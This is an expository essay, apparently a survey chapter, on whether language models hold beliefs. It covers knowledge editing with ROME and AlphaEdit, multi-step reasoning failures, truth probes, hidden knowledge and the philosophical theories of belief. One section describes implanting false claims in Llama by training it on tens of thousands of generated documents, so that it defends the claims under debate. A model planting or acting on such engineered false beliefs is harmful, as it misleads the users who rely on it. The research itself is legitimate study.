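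The last four problems concern whether models have beliefs to edit. A model may simulate many authors who disagree with one another, or it may be more like a database, whose users are responsible for keeping it consistent. Training on fixed text doesn't teach a model how to revise beliefs, so a few training steps on one sentence may not cause anything like revision. Finally, a model can express 80 percent confidence by assigning an answer 80 percent probability or by writing that it is 80 percent sure, and an edit could change one without the other.

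The researchers built an artificial world from Wikidata so that their test would have definite right answers. In this world some facts made others likely. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on 204 million tokens of text about this world, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the 100,000 facts. They then edited the model by training rank-one changes to the second matrix of the feed-forward layers, which ROME also changes. For comparison, they calculated what a Bayesian agent would believe after the same text and edit.

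In one case, they changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian agent calculates her occupation as

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{Coates}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school}) \; p(\text{school} \mid \text{Coates})$$

so her most likely occupation went from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new school but didn't change the occupation.

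This was typical. When an edit should have changed the answer to a second question about the same subject, the model agreed with the Bayesian agent on that answer 97 percent of the time before the edit and 1 percent after it. The average error in the probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Answers about other subjects hardly changed. The model also failed to connect a statement with the same statement followed by "is true", and the edits raised the average discrepancy from 0.40 to 0.52.

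The 1 percent figure comes from a stricter test than it appears to. In the formula, sentences about Coates's own occupation count only towards the totals for her school. That is correct in the artificial world, where the occupation in each sentence is drawn independently from those typical of the school. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after a correction about her education. The model was also small, and it may have memorised each occupation without learning that occupations depend on schools. It violated the rules of logic even before any edit, so the edits didn't cause all of its incoherence.

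*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* had earlier found the same unevenness in models that had not been edited. It tested models of about 100 million weights, trained to judge statements true or false, on pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the models accepted the first statement, they judged the second correctly 86 percent of the time, but when they denied the second, they denied the first only 16.5 percent of the time, although logic requires it just as strictly.

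The same study changed thousands of answers one at a time and recorded which others changed. Every answer was connected to at least one other, but the researchers could see no reason for the individual connections. In one dataset of about 10,400 claims, the most disruptive 5 percent of changes each made at least 211 correct answers wrong.

### Using an edited fact as a step

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested consequences that are easier to agree on. Suppose an editor changes a model so that it gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and take account of Carminowe when asked what Prince's siblings do for a living. It should also list Carminowe as a sibling when a question refers to Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records or as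 Prince Roger Nelson. It should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling, and its answer about Prince's mother should not change.

Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on 5,000 edits of this kind. The methods changed the intended fact but did badly on most of the other questions, though larger models did better. They got the best results by leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt. So the models could work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, and much of the failure came from how the edits had put it into the weights.

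MQuAKE, another test from 2023, uses questions that take two, three or four steps to answer, including steps that depend on edited facts. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models did worse on both tests as the number of steps increased.

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit facts in GPT-2 XL, then tested the model on a revised version of MQuAKE. It recalled the edited fact 61.5 percent of the time but answered only 12.5 percent of the multi-step questions correctly. Its accuracy was 17.8 percent on two-step questions, 9.8 percent on three-step questions and 8.5 percent on four-step questions.

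Some decline is inevitable, because a chain fails if any step fails. If each step had succeeded independently 61.5 percent of the time, GPT-2 XL would have scored about 38, 23 and 14 percent on two-, three- and four-step questions. It did much worse. GPT-J recalled 52.5 percent of the edited facts, so by the same calculation it would have scored 28 percent on two-step questions, but it scored 32.9 percent. The steps are not really independent, and a model may know the unedited facts better than the edited ones. Still, GPT-J's overall drop from 52.5 to 23.2 percent could come mostly from ordinary errors accumulating across steps.

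Zhao and colleagues also traced 100 two-step questions through a smaller model, GPT-2 Large. They found components in the middle and late layers that mattered for two-step questions but not for direct recall. Some attention heads mainly affected the intermediate answer, and others the final one. When they trained low-rank changes only in the components they traced, GPT-2 XL's multi-step score rose to 49 percent. But they used multi-step prompts to find those components, so the method may help less with consequences nobody thought to trace.

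*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the position of a ROME edit matters, using two-step questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" An edit could change the first step, by making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, or the second, by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The table gives the percentage of questions GPT-J answered correctly when asked for the edited fact directly and when asked the two-step question.

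| Layers edited | First step edited: direct | First step edited: two-step | Second step edited: direct | Second step edited: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

After an edit at layer 5, GPT-J usually gave the new country when asked about the Burj Khalifa by name, but almost never when the edited fact was the second step and the model first had to work out that the building was the Burj Khalifa. By the time the model has identified the building, the computation has already passed layer 5, and the later layers still hold whatever supports the old answer. An edit at layer 20 was much weaker overall, but the model could use the new fact as a second step about a third as often as it could recall it directly,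 compared with a twentieth as often after the edit at layer 5.

Putting copies in six layers raised the score to 39.8 percent, but the score for preserving neighbouring facts fell from 76 to 17 percent and the model's text became repetitive. A person who came to believe that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain could use that belief in different kinds of inference after learning it once.

He and colleagues asked for answers without written intermediate steps. A model that first writes "Burj Khalifa" runs through all its layers again with the name in the text, which gives the edit at layer 5 another chance to affect the answer. Their explanation therefore applies to recall without written steps, whereas today's models often reason in writing.

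Ordinary training can also leave a fact usable in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't supply A when asked about B, a failure they called the reversal curse. He and colleagues note a similar problem with edits, and Guo, Mao and Guo also found it in diffusion models. The failure is easier to explain if the weights store a one-way link from one name to another than if they store a proposition, which has no direction.

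### Facts taught by documents

An editor can also teach a model a false claim by training it on thousands of documents that present the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, the refinement of ROME that projects edits away from protected keys. The paper tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Some claims were plausible, such as an invented decision by a golfer, and some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

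For each claim, another language model generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

One way to measure generality is to give a model tasks that depend on a claim without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Models mostly used the false temperature in such tasks, whether they had learned it from training documents or had it in their prompt. AlphaEdit often established one aspect of a claim without the rest.

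To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or they had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, and so did models edited with AlphaEdit. Models trained on documents usually kept all but the most absurd claims, and some tried to persuade the other model.

Slocum and colleagues used probes to test whether a model internally represented implanted claims in the same way as true statements. After training on documents, it often did, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge could still be distinguished from true statements. The model also treated those claims inconsistently. When trained on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

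Documents did better than edits in these results, but they also contained far more information. Each set of documents expanded on a multi-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, with background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences. If the claim placed a tower in Rome, the description could specify whether the tower had moved or had always been there, which a bare triple leaves open. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the same description broken into single-sentence edits, so AlphaEdit had to combine many separate changes.

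The documents may also have taught the model some of the answers that the tests counted as inferences. This is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because budgets for bakery equipment are only distantly related to a recipe. Training on varied documents also worked better than training on paraphrases of the description, so the model seems to need examples of a fact in use as well as statements of it.

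### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two believers can give the same answer with the same confidence and still respond differently to new evidence. Suppose each of them is estimating how often a coin lands heads. If they start with no preference between possible rates, then after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses their probability for heads on the next toss is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Starting from a uniform prior over a coin's bias, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51.

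Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. (This has nothing to do with the weights of a network.) They gave nine language models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written record of 64 tosses or a summary of how many were heads. For an ideal observer, these are the same evidence. The researchers then added more tosses and measured how much of the old estimate survived, $a$, and how strongly the estimate followed the proportion of heads in the new tosses, $S$. After $m$ new tosses, the evidence weight is

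$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

A Bayesian's estimate after 64 tosses carries the weight of 64 observations ($w = 64$). Across the nine models, the record carried the weight of 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In six of the models, Li and colleagues matched cases in which the record and the summary produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. The estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record in four models, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far in one, and the two moved about equally in the other.

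The researchers could also produce an estimate without evidence by adding a steering vector to the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, sixteen new tosses removed at least 88 percent of the vector's effect, while an estimate based on a real record kept 42 percent of its content. An irrelevant passage of the same length left the steered estimate in place, so the new evidence caused the loss. In Qwen3.8, a newer model with 27 billion weights, a steered estimate could last about as well as one based on a real record.

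Li and colleagues propose that these models recover the count of their evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping it. Consistent with this, when three of the models first wrote out their reasoning and the counts, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form.

These results concern beliefs set up in the prompt or the activations, and Li and colleagues did not test edits to the weights. But the results suggest measuring how much evidence it takes to change an answer, which scores for edited answers can't show. A ROME edit can make "Rome" very probable without training the model on any text that supports it. A model that had learned the same answer from thousands of documents might respond quite differently to a single sentence saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Slocum and colleagues' debates come close to testing this, but they measure only whether the model keeps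 its answer.

### Whether language models ought to be coherent

This section has so far treated incoherence as a failure, but Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether language models are subject to a norm of coherence at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because no norm of rationality applies to it.

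They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Imagining that you are a chef when you aren't one is not defective, but believing it is defective. In a model trained only to predict text, the function of the internal states is to predict text, so a false representation that predicts text well is not defective. Such a model has no beliefs in this sense. There is also no reason to demand coherence from it, since the text it models is full of contradictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states truth as an additional aim, and then coherence norms apply.

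For these models, Hofweber and colleagues define the credence in a proposition by comparing how likely the model is to assent and to dissent when asked about it:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of answers such as "yes" and "sure", and $ds(p)$ is that of answers such as "no". This definition does not require $cr(p)$ and $cr(\text{not } p)$ to add up to one. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show that they should. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both propositions. Scoring each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) gives a total error of $0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$, whichever proposition is true. Credences of 0.5 in both would give a total error of 0.50, so they would be more accurate in either case. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to keep its credences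 coherent.

Norms for changing beliefs are distinct from coherence norms. Bayesian updating is a response to evidence, and Hofweber and colleagues don't think present language models have evidence in the relevant sense. An edit is made to a model from outside, so the change itself is neither rational nor irrational. But if coherence norms apply to the model, they apply to whatever state the edit leaves it in.

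On this view, many of the experiments tested the wrong models. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J learned only to predict text, so their failures to draw consequences would not be irrational. The Llama model in Slocum and colleagues' study is a better candidate. Even there, incoherence is hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing to aim at truth or may be accurately reproducing contradictory training text. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the argument from human feedback, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true, even when it is false.

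However, even if GPT-J is exempt from rational criticism, it doesn't follow that it believes the tower is in Rome. Weak holism is a claim about what it takes to have a belief, so a system that lacked nearly all the related beliefs would lack this one too, even if no rational norm applied to it.

A more direct defence of edited models is that people also fail to draw consequences from their beliefs. David Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, and he relied on different ones on different occasions. Nobody would conclude that he had no beliefs about Nassau Street, so a few missed consequences can't show that GPT-J has no belief about the Eiffel Tower.

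But Lewis changed his mind once he considered the three beliefs together. People tend to miss consequences that are remote or that they have no occasion to think about, and they usually feel some pressure to revise when someone points out a conflict. GPT-J's failures in He and colleagues' experiment have a different cause. The model missed a consequence one step away because the edit was in layer 5 and the fact was needed in a later layer. To find out whether an edited model would revise its answers as Lewis revised his beliefs, an experimenter would have to put the conflicting answers together in the prompt and see whether the model drops one. Any such change would last only for that prompt.

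## Belief as a representation, a disposition or an interpretation

After GPT-J was edited to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, it usually answered "Spain" when asked directly for the country, but rarely when it first had to work out which building was meant. Whether it believed that the Burj Khalifa was in Spain depends on what a belief is, so people who agreed about every weight and every answer could still disagree. A representationalist would look for an inner state with that content, a dispositionalist would consider all the answers GPT-J would give, and an interpretationist would check how well attributing the belief to GPT-J predicted those answers.

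### Tags for true and false

For a representationalist, the inner state must also carry information and help to cause behaviour as beliefs do. Such a state is hard to recognise in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, where the tag then affects the model's output.

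The usual tool is a probe. The experimenter runs the model on a statement such as "Paris is in France", records the vector $h$ at the last token, and calculates

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

as the probability that the model represents the statement as true. The vector $w$ and the number $b$ come from fitting the probe to statements that the experimenter knows to be true or false. Since $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, researchers call it a truth direction.

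Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating such tags as beliefs:

- Accuracy: most of the tags are right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the tags roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
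- Use: the tags influence the output as beliefs would.

Each is a matter of degree and can mislead on its own. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

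A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of each activation is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second entry is the same except that "not" reverses its sign:

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Italy | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Italy | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) |

The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both classify the first two statements perfectly, so a probe trained only on statements like these could learn either. On the last two statements, $(1, 0)$ is still always right, but $(0, 1)$ is always wrong because it tracks whether the two names belong together and ignores the "not". Real models may have directions of both kinds. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) cites work by Bürger and colleagues that found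 one general truth direction and another that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

An experimenter can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer's credences in "even" and "odd" add up to one. But too many other properties also pass this test. For example, the sentences that are true in some imaginary world are consistent with one another, and a probe could also pick up what most Westerners believe.

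Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate how to test whether a model uses the tag. An experimenter could push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the tag was playing some of the role of a belief. The experiment they report, by Marks and Tegmark (2023), was narrower. It altered the supposed truth direction while the model judged whether a statement was true, so the output was only a verdict on that statement.

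Marks and Tegmark also found that a linear boundary clearly separates true from false statements in the activations, and that probes trained on one dataset can work on others. But in some cases the direction that separates true from false differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against uniformity.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

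This is the best evidence so far for belief-like representations in language models, but two parts of it need careful interpretation. First, a probe trained on two subjects can classify both correctly even if their truth directions are perpendicular. For example, if true statements about cities lie at $(1, 0)$ and false ones at $(-1, 0)$, while true statements about plants lie at $(0, 1)$ and false ones at $(0, -1)$, the probe can learn $(1, 1)$ and classify everything correctly. A better test of uniformity therefore uses a subject that the probe was not trained on. Second, Wang and Veitch raised a problem with steering for truthfulness that also applies to the paper's claim about heads. Their best edits at random heads often worked as well as their best edits at heads with accurate probes.

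Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have inner representations, without relying on a truth tag. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an inner representation: it should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a selective process such as evolution or training. One of their examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. They conclude that language models meet all five conditions and have robust representations of the world. They leave open whether the models are disposed to act in the stable ways that belief and desire require.

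### A truth direction is not a store of facts

A truth direction contains none of the facts it helps to classify. The same vector $w$ is used for statements about the Eiffel Tower, penguins and Proust. Each statement has its own activation $h$, which the model computes only when it is given the statement. If an edit makes the model represent "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true, the edit has probably moved that statement's activation along the direction without changing the direction itself.

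Chalmers sets a much more ambitious goal, thought logging, which means building systems that list all of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A truth probe does only part of this, because it can indicate whether the model takes a given statement to be true but can't supply the statements.

Goldstein and Levinstein's candidates for representations are activations too, so they can't be standing beliefs. The obvious candidate for a standing belief about the tower is whatever in the weights would put the statement on the true side of the direction if the model processed it. That is a disposition to produce an activation. Ramsey and colleagues considered dispositions of this kind in 1990 as a way to find beliefs in their network. So a representationalist who relies on truth directions has evidence about occurrent beliefs, but needs something like the dispositionalist's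 account for standing ones.

### What a probe cannot rule out

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. Accepting a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when preparing his defence but not when deciding whether to lend him money. Accepted claims are often true, guide behaviour and have to fit together to some extent, so they could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes, because belief should respond to the evidence but not to the stakes.

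Fragmented belief causes a similar problem. Lewis acted on different beliefs about Nassau Street on different occasions, so an observer who saw him on only one would have missed the conflict between them. A probe trained on a list of isolated statements may capture only one fragment.

Representationalists reply that language models reverse the usual balance of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein say that there is much less behavioural evidence about them than about people, but "perfect internal access". Herrmann and Levinstein add that economists can get people to reveal their credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model. But an experimenter can inspect or change any of the model's activations and start again from the same state. The point about limited behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now also act through tools, write code and send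 e-mails, as Friedman and Duede point out.

Friedman and Duede are right about method, but their argument doesn't refute representationalism. Doctors needed to observe symptoms to find out which bacterium causes cholera, but the infection isn't the same thing as its symptoms. Likewise, researchers may need to observe behaviour in many settings to work out which inner state is a belief, even if the belief is that state. They could also use the same probe in all those settings, raising the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, and see whether the tag changes.

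One of Friedman and Duede's own examples supports this combined approach. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish using broad signals that covered the whole body. When they observed the fish catching prey, they realised that prey produces narrow signals and that broad ones are mainly for communication. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

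### Which prompts count

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will typically say so when asked, infer that it is in France, buy a ticket to Paris to see it, and feel surprised by a photograph of it in Rome. No single disposition is essential, and a person with only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. The feeling of surprise is hard to attribute to language models, since it may require consciousness. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel offers a revised concept, "belief*", to avoid the question of consciousness.

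The best evidence for belief in this sense is that models give the same correct answer in many different settings. How often they do so depends heavily on which settings count. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. They give two definitions. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$ among those that are clearly right or wrong, then

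$$\text{the model encodes } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f$$

$$\text{the model knows } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

For each question in $E_f$, the model receives the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence or answer a question. The questions in $Q_f$ test the fact without that text, twice in each direction. For example, a model should be able to answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

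The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, which meets the first definition. They did not meet the second for 25 to 33 percent of the facts, which they failed to recall without written reasoning. The models encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 percent.

Requiring success on only some questions is too lenient a test of belief. Someone who can finish a line of a song only when another person sings the beginning has a disposition to produce the right word, but that disposition is a poor guide to what they believe. Requiring success on every question is too strict, since people can believe something and still fail to think of it when the question is phrased in an unfamiliar way. Schwitzgebel's account allows beliefs to be partial, so it needs neither standard, but it doesn't specify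 how much each disposition counts.

Dispositions can also go unexpressed. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops it. Similarly, a model that says the tower is in Rome because a user insists on it may still be disposed to say "Paris" without that pressure. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models and found that some ways of expressing a belief persuaded them more consistently than others. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to go along with the context less.

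A dispositionalist therefore has to say which prompts hide a belief and which reveal that it is missing. The natural choice is to give most weight to sincere questions, asked without misleading claims or a fictional setting. But this already assumes an idea of how a believer should respond, and critics can object that dispositions alone don't supply one.

Even sincere questions may not be enough, because a model's reports about itself can differ from its behavior. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options described by graded attributes, then compared the attribute each model reported as most important with the priorities implied by its choices. The implied priorities predicted the choices, but the models' reports only partly matched those priorities. A test of belief should therefore include choices that depend on the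 belief as well as direct questions about it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists don't need a fixed list of dispositions. On Goldstein and Lederman's version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned this idea into a statistical test.

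Nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas. They had to judge whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case required 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

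The decisions included bets, tasks with different penalties for different errors, and instructions to act above a given probability. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability $z$ is above one third, because then $2z > 1 - z$. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, a rational agent should act above the same probability.

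Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single degree of belief, $z$, lies behind all the answers to a case. For decision $j$, the probability of answering yes follows

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, while $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. After fitting these numbers on some cases, they inferred $z$ for new cases from one group of answers and used it to predict the other answers. They mainly measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower.

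Adding a second hidden number made no detectable improvement. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate in an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. In those models, the stated probability alone had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models often had different switching points for logically equivalent decisions, and some models needed more confidence to act when the choice was a bet.

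However, *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that consistency did not improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematics improved it, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. The two results may be compatible, since Smolin and Wilder ranked models by capability, which depends on more than size, and tested decisions about single cases.

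These are judgements about cases rather than recalled facts. The model's weights did not store whether a particular patient had kidney disease, so the model had to work it out from the information it received. Applying the method to an edited fact would require many tasks that depend on where the Eiffel Tower is, such as planning a trip or choosing a time zone, and one degree of belief would have to predict performance on all of them. The edited GPT-J would probably do badly unless we gave two-step questions their own, much higher switching point. The formula would then fit, but the supposed belief would be much less useful for prediction.

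Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the belief $z$ belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Degrees of belief about a case therefore belong partly to a particular conversation. A standing belief about the Eiffel Tower, if there is one, belongs to the weights that all the conversations share.

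The main objection to interpretationism is that it makes belief too easy to have. A medical calculator that computes one risk score and compares it with a series of thresholds would fit Smolin and Wilder's formula perfectly, and nobody thinks it has beliefs about patients. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator can't play Werewolf, and that ascribing beliefs is worthwhile only for systems that handle many kinds of problem. This is reasonable, but it makes belief depend on how wide a range of behaviour we demand. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

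### Facts that a model holds but does not state

The three theories give different results when a model holds information that it doesn't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They define a model's knowledge of an answer as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if a probe yields a higher share than every score based on the outputs.

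They asked three models with seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose number is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of generating them, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

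On average, the probe found 40 percent more knowledge than the best score based on outputs, with 57 percent more for Google's Gemma model and 14 percent more for Meta's Llama. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these successes could be luck. All the sampled answers were wrong in 56 percent of questions, so ranking at random would produce the whole 9 percent if each of those questions had about five wrong candidates. A thousand samples probably contain many more wrong candidates than that, which would make luck much less likely.

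The probe could not have supplied the facts, since the researchers trained it on other questions. But it read the activations after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer together, so Gekhman and colleagues found something closer to recognition than to recall. The model's activations distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" when someone supplies both, even if nothing in the model brings up "Volvo Buses" unprompted. The researchers also tested only one wording of each question and didn't check related facts.

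For the representationalist, these states meet the accuracy requirement, but it is not clear that they meet the use requirement. Selecting answers with the probe raised accuracy by 12 percent relative to the model's normal method of answering, but in that experiment an outside program, not the model, used the information.

Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason in intermediate text recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. This is surprising for questions that need only one step. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traced the benefit to two mechanisms. Generating more tokens gives the network extra computation, which helps regardless of their content. Writing down related facts can also lead the model to the answer, much as someone might remember a singer's name by thinking of her songs.

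*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concluded that they don't produce the reasoning that best helps them recall facts by default, and that training with rewards for correct answers can improve this reasoning.

An answer that appears after reasoning may be a new inference. Calderon and colleagues therefore measured encoding without reasoning, and they created a separate category for facts that a model had not encoded and could answer only by reasoning. Similarly, a person who takes a minute to remember a name already had the belief, but one who works out for the first time that 391 is 17 times 23 did not. Extra computation looks more like remembering, because the added text needn't contain any premises. Related facts are harder to classify, since they may either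 help the model recall the answer or give it evidence for a new inference.

### What locating a fact would settle

The search for where a model stores facts matters most to representationalists. If GPT-J has an explicit belief about the Eiffel Tower, some state in it should hold this content and be active when the belief is in use. That state could spread across many layers, so failing to find a compact site wouldn't count against their view. But if researchers could explain all the answers and still found no common state behind them, a representationalist would have to conclude that GPT-J had no such belief, or that it derived the answer from other beliefs. The lookup layers that Guo, Syed and colleagues found don't yet qualify as a state with this specific content, because they serve a whole kind of fact.

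A dispositionalist can treat a fact's location in the network as an explanation of the belief. Chemists explain why sugar dissolves by its molecular structure, but sugar was soluble before anyone knew that structure. Similarly, if researchers failed to locate a fact, a dispositionalist would lack this explanation but could still say that the network has the belief. Locations can still explain why a network has some dispositions but not others, as the position of the edit did for the Burj Khalifa.

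For interpretationists, whether locating a fact inside a network matters depends on what evidence they allow. Chalmers contrasts two versions of the project from the 1970s. Davidson's interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs from behaviour alone, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about the person. Locating a fact can't make any difference on Davidson's version, but on Lewis's it could help to choose between two sets of beliefs that fit the behaviour equally well. Neither version requires a separate place for each belief. It would be a more serious problem if a model turned out to be just a giant table of memorised replies, which Clark wanted to exclude even though he otherwise ignored internal structure.

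### Four doubtful cases

Suppose first that an edit has made a model say "Rome", while other layers still support "Paris". Holmov and colleagues recovered many original answers by deleting weights, but this doesn't show that the edited model was disposed to give them, because deleting weights creates a different network, whereas unpacking a glass leaves the same glass. The case for calling the old fact a belief is stronger if it still affects the edited model's own answers, as it may in two-step questions. The model might then have one belief for direct questions and another for inference, just as Lewis had conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street.

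A fact that only a probe can find is the hardest case for representationalists, because the model encodes the information but may not use it. They could test whether it does by changing the state that encodes the fact and checking whether any of the model's answers change. The dispositional and interpretational theories require some behaviour, which could include accepting the right answer when someone offers it.

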